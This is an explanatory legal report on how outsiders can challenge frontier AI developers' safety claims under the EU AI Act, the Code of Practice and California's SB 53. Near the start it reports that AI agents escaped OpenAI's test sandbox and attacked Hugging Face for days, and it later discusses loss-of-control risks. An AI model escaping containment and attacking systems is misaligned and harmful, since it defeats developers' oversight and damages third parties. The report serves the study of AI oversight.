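# Statutory channels for challenging frontier AI safety claims in the EU and California

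## Safety claims in law and what it takes to contest them

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish statements about how safe those models are. Typically, a developer reports that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. These statements used to be voluntary, but the European Union and California now require many of them by law. People outside the companies have some legal ways to dispute them.

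The EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission supervises those companies through its AI Office. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it issued its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under it, and the state's Attorney General can sue over breaches.

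A safety claim is a developer's statement, in a document it publishes or files with an authority, that a model's risks are acceptable or that the company follows its own safety rules. A channel is a procedure that the law creates or recognises for bringing a safety claim before a public authority. An outsider is anyone other than the company itself, such as a researcher, customer, rival or campaign group. The developer's employees count as insiders where separate rules apply to them.

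According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed research environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. This wording is the Attorney General's hostile paraphrase. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November, calling the company's safety claims misleading. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman responds that the suit singles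 out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports.

OpenAI's assurances combined a claim of fact, that staff were watching the test runs, with a judgement that the sandbox would contain models of that strength. An ordinary reader in June 2026 could not have checked either.

### Which developers have to make safety claims

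Both laws select models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

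Under SB 53, most of what an outsider might want to dispute comes only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it need not publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so SB 53 contains no fine for a smaller one that breaks the rules that apply to it.

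It is hard to find out which companies these are. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. There may be others, because a developer's transparency report does not have to state how much computation it used. A company can therefore publish everything the report requires without outsiders being able to tell whether it was obliged to.

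Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a much higher figure of five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the computation threshold, and it treats the revenue threshold as a separate route to coverage, although under the law a company must first meet the computation threshold. LawAI's count is more careful, but it is most of a year old and cannot settle which companies are covered today. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed which companies such rules should cover among the choices facing California.

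California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Until they can, a developer could answer a challenge under SB 53 by denying that the act applies to it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of this year's incidents, have less scope to do this in Europe. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that both have signed the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

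### The documents

A developer can give safety assurances anywhere, such as in a blog post or an interview, but the laws also require it to make commitments in certain documents.

In California, the main document containing safety claims is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must publish on its website, review every year and follow. It covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would regard a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of third-party assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

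A transparency report covers a single model. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and may include it in a longer system card, the technical document developers commonly issue with a model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The claim that a particular model is safe enough appears in this report.

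Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are safety claims, but the public cannot read them because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

All these documents concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that this definition excludes a cyberattack that a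 human directs a model to carry out, however large, as well as hundreds of deaths that occur through separate incidents. Someone mainly worried about criminals using a model as a hacking tool may therefore find no statement to dispute in the required documents.

SB 53 also does not set the level of safety that a framework must reach. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and must then keep to them. Ziosi describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. This is awkward for challengers, because a company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised but may well comply if it openly adopts a lenient threshold and applies it faithfully.

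The European documents have similar names, but their primary reader is the regulator. A company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice writes its own framework and gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

### Release without a licence

Neither law requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. According to the law firm Goodwin, a stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms, safety testing and audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a working group to draft a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and its ideas shaped the present act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules up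 to June 2026, likewise finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

A challenge to a safety claim usually comes after the developer has acted on the claim. The developer can publish its transparency report on release day, so customers are already using the model by the time an outside expert has read the report.

Safety claims about experimental models may be older still, and harder to contest. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than mainly development or evaluation. A model that stays in the laboratory therefore needs no report, and the only required documents that deal with its internal use are the developer's framework and confidential filings. Whether EU law covers such models is disputed. Hardwareluxx's *EU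 fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so legal specialists doubt that it covers the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading would put claims like OpenAI's within the AI Office's authority, but it is one official's interpretation, and the companies may challenge it in court.

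### Contesting a claim and informing an authority

Contesting a claim, in the full sense, means starting a process in which the developer must defend the claim and someone with authority decides whether it stands. Informing an authority is much weaker, because an outsider can submit a document or report a suspicion, but the authority may investigate or do nothing.

Bonta's lawsuit contests OpenAI's assurances, because OpenAI has to answer in San Francisco Superior Court and a judge can rule on whether those assurances misled people. A member of the public who reports a dangerous incident to Cal OES only informs the office, which under SB 53 "shall review" incident reports from developers but "may review" those from the public.

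ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports how Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described the Commission's inquiries up to early November. The Commission asked the largest companies how they use external experts to test their models and how they monitor models on the market. The AI Office was still analysing their replies when it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

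The journalists informed the authority without using any formal channel, and companies now have to explain themselves. But the journalists are not party to that exchange, and it does not have to end in a decision. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. As of Hardwareluxx's report in October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction.

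### Five questions for any channel

How close a channel comes to a real contest depends on five things.

1. Who may open it? Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties have no right of action over a developer's noncompliance. An outsider with excellent evidence still has to persuade that one office to act.

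2. What must the challenger show? It is one thing to prove that a company skipped a test its framework promised, which may take a single internal record. Proving that it misjudged the chance of a catastrophe takes technical evidence, and reasonable experts will disagree about what the evidence implies.

3. What evidence can the challenger see? A developer may redact its SB 53 documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but the act gives an outsider no right to read it. Even a prosecutor can struggle. Bonta alleges that OpenAI met his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications; the company says that it has engaged constructively with his office.

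4. Must the authority answer? An authority can have a duty to receive a report, a further duty to examine it, and a further one still to tell the sender what it concluded. For reports from the public, SB 53 stops at the first: Cal OES must set up a mechanism to take them in, and the act contains no duty to reply.

5. What can the authority order? Here the two laws are far apart. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission can evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large" in the first place. California has no power to order an immediate shutdown. A state report of 16 November 2026 proposes one for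 imminent catastrophic threats, but as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes, its recommendations need legislation to take effect. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they include state licences for the auditors who check developers' models, and possibly having officials rather than the companies assign the auditors their work.

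## The scientific panel's qualified alert

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model is dangerous, it can send the Office a qualified alert, a formal notice with reasons. The Office must then decide whether to use its powers over the model's provider. Only the panel can issue an alert, so other researchers depend on its members to take up their findings.

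### The two grounds

The panel may send an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 of the Act, which define the class of models with systemic risk.

The first ground concerns danger. Evidence that a particular model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent would probably be concrete enough, but a general worry that models are improving too fast would not. Article 90 does not define "at Union level", but a model on sale across the EU will usually have the same flaw in every member state.

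The panel can issue an alert without showing that the developer's safety claim is false, or even reading it. An alert that a model poses a concrete risk will usually contradict a claim that its risks are acceptable. But if a developer falsely states that it ran a test, and nothing suggests that the model is dangerous, the panel has no ground for an alert.

The second ground for an alert is that a model appears to meet the conditions of Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model meets these conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a set threshold. It also meets them if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as model size, training data size and number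 of registered users. An alert can lead the Commission to designate the model, and the provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. This ground is useful when a developer keeps its training computation secret, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect that the model meets the conditions.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, well short of proof, and no article on alerts specifies how much evidence it requires. The alert must contain a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative, so a published paper or a test run by a member could support an alert.

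### From suspicion to decision

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert, and the regulation requires no minimum number of members to start a draft. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors.

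If the drafters need documents that only the provider has, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. At least one third of the panel's members, or 20 out of 60, must support the request. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without the documents and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The Office has two weeks to decide, must take the provider's trade secrets into account, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, for a limited time, and the Office can withhold them if it foresees a security risk.

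Members who start an alert themselves face an extra obstacle, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat, the panel's administrative office, can make such a request. The AI Office runs the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. These members therefore need the cooperation of the Secretariat, and then of the AI Office, before they can read a provider's documents.

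The panel then votes. The European Commission's regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel". This counts all members, including those who do not vote, so a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour. If only 40 members took part, the alert would still need 31 votes, more than three quarters of the participants. Abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against.

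Only the rapporteur and two contributors have access to confidential documents, so if the alert rests on such documents, at least 28 of those 31 votes must come from members who have not read them. The regulation does not make clear how much the three may tell their colleagues.

The panel's rules of procedure could make an alert easier to approve. They must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel adopted that method for alerts, members who did not respond would in effect support an alert instead of blocking it.

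After a successful vote, the panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide whether to launch measures, such as a request for information or an evaluation of the model. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. The Office may ask for more information at any time before it decides, which postpones the deadline because the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may do this. It also does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents.

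If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

The public may never learn that an alert existed. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential information, but this duty does not mention alerts. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" as separate items, which suggests that the duty does not cover alerts. In the call, the Commission also promises that the panel will work transparently, with exceptions only on the grounds in the EU's law on public access to documents. An outsider who suspected that an alert existed could cite that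 promise when asking to see it.

### Whether an alert obliges the Commission to act

Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may exercise the powers" that the Act gives it over model providers once it receives an alert. The preamble's paragraph on the panel, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, is more strongly worded and describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Read alone, that wording suggests that an investigation follows every alert.

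The article prevails, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot add duties missing from its articles. The implementing regulation is consistent with the article, since it requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and make a decision, which can be to close the alert. The panel also has discretion. Under Article 90 it "may" send an alert, so members who suspect a serious risk can vote against sending one without breaking any rule.

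The Commission can also act without an alert. It sent its first requests for information in August 2026 and has published nothing linking them to an alert. The practical advantage of a complete alert is that the Office must either act on it or close it, whereas it can leave a suspicion raised informally unaddressed indefinitely.

The Commission once planned a larger role for alerts. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on them to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

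### The panel and its independence

The Commission invited applications in June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and documented expertise in at least one listed field, such as testing what models can do, cyberattacks, loss of control or measuring training computation. The term was 24 months and renewable. Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds applied. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026.

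At least four fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU states or of the other three European Economic Area states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. No country may have more than three members, and each of these states should have at least one if it has a suitable candidate. The European Commission's list of members shows 49 such nationals among the 60, one more than the minimum. The other eleven include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work at universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës from Belgium as vice-chair.

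During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Earlier ties do not automatically exclude applicants, but they must declare them. The European Commission's form covers jobs, consultancy, legal representation, unpaid posts and research support from the previous five years, including support to the institution where the expert works. Applicants must also declare larger current investments and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders can check them. Zenner considers some contact with industry tolerable, because the best specialists have often had research grants or testing contracts from AI companies. He thinks the panel can be impartial as a group if enough members have no such ties.

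The Commission has some influence over the panel. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but they need the Secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure. The Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions on independence or confidentiality. It pays members only for work as rapporteur or contributor on tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who write an alert on their own initiative receive no fee.

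One member also appears to advise the Office directly. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and the Commission's list of panel members, updated on 5 November, includes someone of that name. There is no public sign that the Commission has interfered with the panel's judgement. Still, an alert that embarrassed the AI Office, for instance by pointing to a risk it had overlooked, would have to come from people who rely on the Office for administrative support and pay.

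### The panel's first six months

There is no public record of any alert. The panel held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The Office also asked what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation,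 weapons risks and loss of control. Five days earlier, the chair had presented the panel to the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The Commission has published the members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. Its page on the panel lists no opinions, recommendations or rules of procedure, although the rules must be public once the panel adopts them. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel will use the silence procedure or how it will handle outside evidence.

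So far, the panel has influenced the Office by advising it. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Office was already questioning the companies. Alerts will matter more when the Office has missed a risk or is reluctant to pursue it, but the panel is not publicly known to have faced such a case yet.

### A university team with a dangerous finding

Suppose a university team in Spain tests a model already on the market and finds that a certain series of prompts reliably gets the model to break into hospital networks without further human help. The developer has stated publicly that its safeguards prevent this. Hospitals in several member states use the software that the model attacks, so the model appears to pose a concrete identifiable risk at Union level.

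The team's simplest option is to write to a member of the panel. The names are public, and most members are academics, so the team may already know one. That member could start a draft alert that includes the team's results, but would then need 30 colleagues to vote for it. The implementing regulation has no procedure for public submissions, and it requires members to respond to the chair and the Secretariat but not to outsiders. The Commission's call gave an e-mail address for the panel, but only for applicants' questions.

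The team might also present its work at a hearing. If three panel members request one, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise a hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence for an alert. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Publication would be a serious drawback if the work concerned a flaw that criminals could exploit before the developer fixed it.

A slower option is to go through Spain's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the Act. It can ask the AI Office for the panel's support. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give the authority reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, who might then examine the finding. But the request must concern the authority's own work under the Act,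 and the team cannot compel the authority to make one under the implementing regulation.

Finally, the team could contact the AI Office directly. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official promised the Office will monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens. The Commission has also launched an online complaints tool with its own rules. If officials took the finding seriously, they could ask the panel for advice without an alert.

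Neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation entitles the team to a reply from the panel. If a member drafted an alert and it received 30 votes, one too few to pass, the team might never learn that there had been a vote. Members must keep confidential what they learn in their work, so even a helpful contact could say little about the provider's response. The team can still publish its results, which may get the Office's attention sooner, since the Commission learned of some of this year's incidents from the press.

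### Should experts decide what becomes an alert?

The AI Office's small size is a good reason to filter alerts. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If every researcher who bypassed a model's safeguards could trigger a two-week deadline, the unit would have little time for other work. An alert that 31 experts support has already withstood questions from people who know how often alarming demonstrations depend on unrealistic set-ups, so a provider would find it hard to dismiss. The European Commission's regulation justifies the majority requirement by citing the consequences an alert can have for a provider.

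Some of the people doing the filtering are also likely to take outside evidence seriously. Before the appointments, Zenner argued that the panel needed independent evaluators outside the large companies who had uncovered the risks of models. Adam Gleave, a member of the panel, runs the research organisation FAR AI, and Moës runs the think tank The Future Society. El Cronista's *UN* reports that both warned in September that only chance, or the narrow goals of the models involved, had so far prevented a major catastrophe.

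The Future Society is also behind an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. A provider facing an alert might object that panel members with such views had made up their minds in advance. This objection is partly answered by the requirement for 31 votes, which prevents a few committed members from issuing an alert alone.

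The filter looks worse for the people who find the failures. El Cronista's report also mentions security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system that independent researchers discovered before the technology companies did. Such researchers have no formal role in the alert procedure, and they depend on panel members to spend their own time, unpaid, on somebody else's finding. A majority of all members is also a demanding threshold for a panel whose members have other jobs and held two regular meetings in their first six months.

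Zenner's criticism of the national quotas adds to this concern. He doubted that every small member state could supply an expert prepared for the most advanced models, and warned against creating another group of AI generalists. If only a dozen members could judge a technical finding about cyberattacks themselves, they would have to persuade at least 19 others to rely on their judgement.

The case for filtering who can start the AI Office's deadline is convincing, but it does not justify denying a team with a serious finding an acknowledgement, or word of whether anyone examined its evidence. With the Secretariat's agreement, the panel could provide for both in its rules of procedure without lowering the threshold for an alert.

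## How the AI Office reviews a developer's model report

When the AI Office receives outside evidence about a model, through the scientific panel or by e-mail, it can compare that evidence with the model report the developer has filed as a signatory of the Code's safety chapter. The Office can question the report's reasoning, test the model and, in the end, have the Commission take the model off the market. But no step in the process requires the Office to approve or reject a report.

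### What the report must argue

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the rules for model reports. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts, and Bengio now sits on the scientific panel.

Before a company can report on a model, it needs a framework that explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each of the four, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide someone without scientific training through producing a virus. The company describes the safeguards it would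 need at each tier, and at least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached.

When the company applies these criteria, it must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of what a model can do and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again before continuing to develop, sell or use the model.

The company chooses its own tiers, just as it chooses its own thresholds under SB 53. But the Code requires it to justify its tiers to the Office and keep its framework at least state of the art, so the Office can object to lenient tiers.

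The model report applies the framework to a particular model. In it, the company justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and explains how it decided to proceed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that its argument about cyberattacks depends on the model being unable to work unattended for more than a day. Anyone who then showed that the model could do so would have refuted the argument by the company's own criterion.

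The report must also describe how the company trained the model, how it expects people to use it and what instructions the model is supposed to follow. It must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant test, the company must add at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check whether an attack reported as failed really failed. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick the ones that make the model look safest. The company must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full abilities, and state the safeguards' known limitations.

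### External evaluators

Companies also have to let independent external evaluators test the model before release. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company, financially or otherwise, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It must have expertise in the risk concerned and protect confidential information. The company chooses the evaluator, but must explain its choice in the model report and attach any of the evaluator's reports that are available, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

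Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions. Under one, a company can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way. This exception suits small or slightly modified models and should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model.

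A company can also go without an evaluator if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible when few organisations have the necessary skills, but the Office must judge from the company's own account whether the search was serious.

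The Code also requires a signatory, after releasing a model, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also receive the model's chains of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, if available. The signatory must publish its criteria for selecting applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

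The Spanish university team with the hospital finding could apply for this access to strengthen its evidence. A refusal would be harder to contest because the Code describes no appeal to the AI Office.

### Filing, updates and confidentiality

A company must give the Office the model report by the time it places the model on the market, so the Office has no guaranteed time to read the report before customers start using the model. The company may black out passages only if national security law requires it to.

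If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late. In the meantime, it submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about wider changes in the risks of AI. The test results, the description of the safeguards and the external evaluators' reports can follow later.

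The Office receives the framework earlier. A company must finalise it at least two weeks before release and give the Office access within five business days, so officials should know the criteria about a week before the model comes out. They can object to the criteria then, but they cannot yet see whether the model meets them.

A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and a development that materially improves testing methods or suggests that the original assessment was wrong. A university's published experiment could therefore oblige a company to revise its safety claim, although the company first judges whether the experiment is good enough. The company must also send an update at least every six months for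 each of its most capable models on the market, unless, for example, the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under the Code, a signatory publishes a summary of its framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

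Developers send the full documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform the European Commission uses to keep them confidential. A summary doesn't have to state the conditions under which a company's justification would fail, so a researcher may show that one of those conditions is met without knowing that this undermines the justification. Someone looking for a developer's reasons may learn more from the transparency report that California requires large frontier developers to publish.

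### What signing the Code changes

Soares writes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in Article 55 of the AI Act bind every provider of a model with systemic risk. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signing offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

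A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta therefore does not have to file a model report in the Code's format, but it must still show that it has dealt with the risks of any model with systemic risk. It can decide what evidence to provide, and the Office has no agreed list of contents to check that evidence against. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises an analysis that lists the different treatment of signatories among the choices that will determine how seriously providers take the EU's approach.

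Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Failing to follow it is not conclusive evidence of a breach either, since the Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but the list of grounds for fines does not mention the Code. If a signatory failed to include its five random samples, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken a duty in the Act itself.

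The Office's silence after a filing is not approval either, because the Code has no procedure for accepting a report and sets no deadline for the Office to respond. The rule that lets a company use an earlier model as a safe point of comparison requires only that the Office has received that model's report and that the company itself found the model's risks acceptable. A developer would therefore be claiming a status that does not exist if it filed a report and then advertised its model as "accepted by the AI Office".

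### From dialogue to fines

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is informal technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and providers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. The Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. The Act also provides for a structured dialogue, which the Office may open with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a change in the provider's conduct. The Office can skip this dialogue, and outsiders have no right to take part in it.

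The first binding step is a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Signatories should have documents to provide, because they have to keep detailed descriptions of their models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

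At this stage the provider must supply the information and explain its decisions. The Commission needs to show only that it requires the information to assess compliance, not that the model is dangerous or that the provider has done anything wrong.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the same access that the provider's employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

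The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, or find others through a public call or a procurement procedure. In assessing an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluation puts more of the burden on the Office, which must produce its own findings instead of depending on the company's description.

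Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The article sets no separate level of evidence for these stronger requests, which only have to be necessary and appropriate. In practice the Commission would need a good case, because a provider could challenge a disproportionate request in court. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine.

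In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for an evaluation or opening formal proceedings. To do this, it needs evidence that at first sight points to an infringement of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An outsider who finds a danger in a model might matter most here, because a demonstration that others can repeat could supply much of that evidence within days.

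During a structured dialogue, a provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This decision is the closest the process comes to formal acceptance, but it covers the promised measures rather than the model report. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

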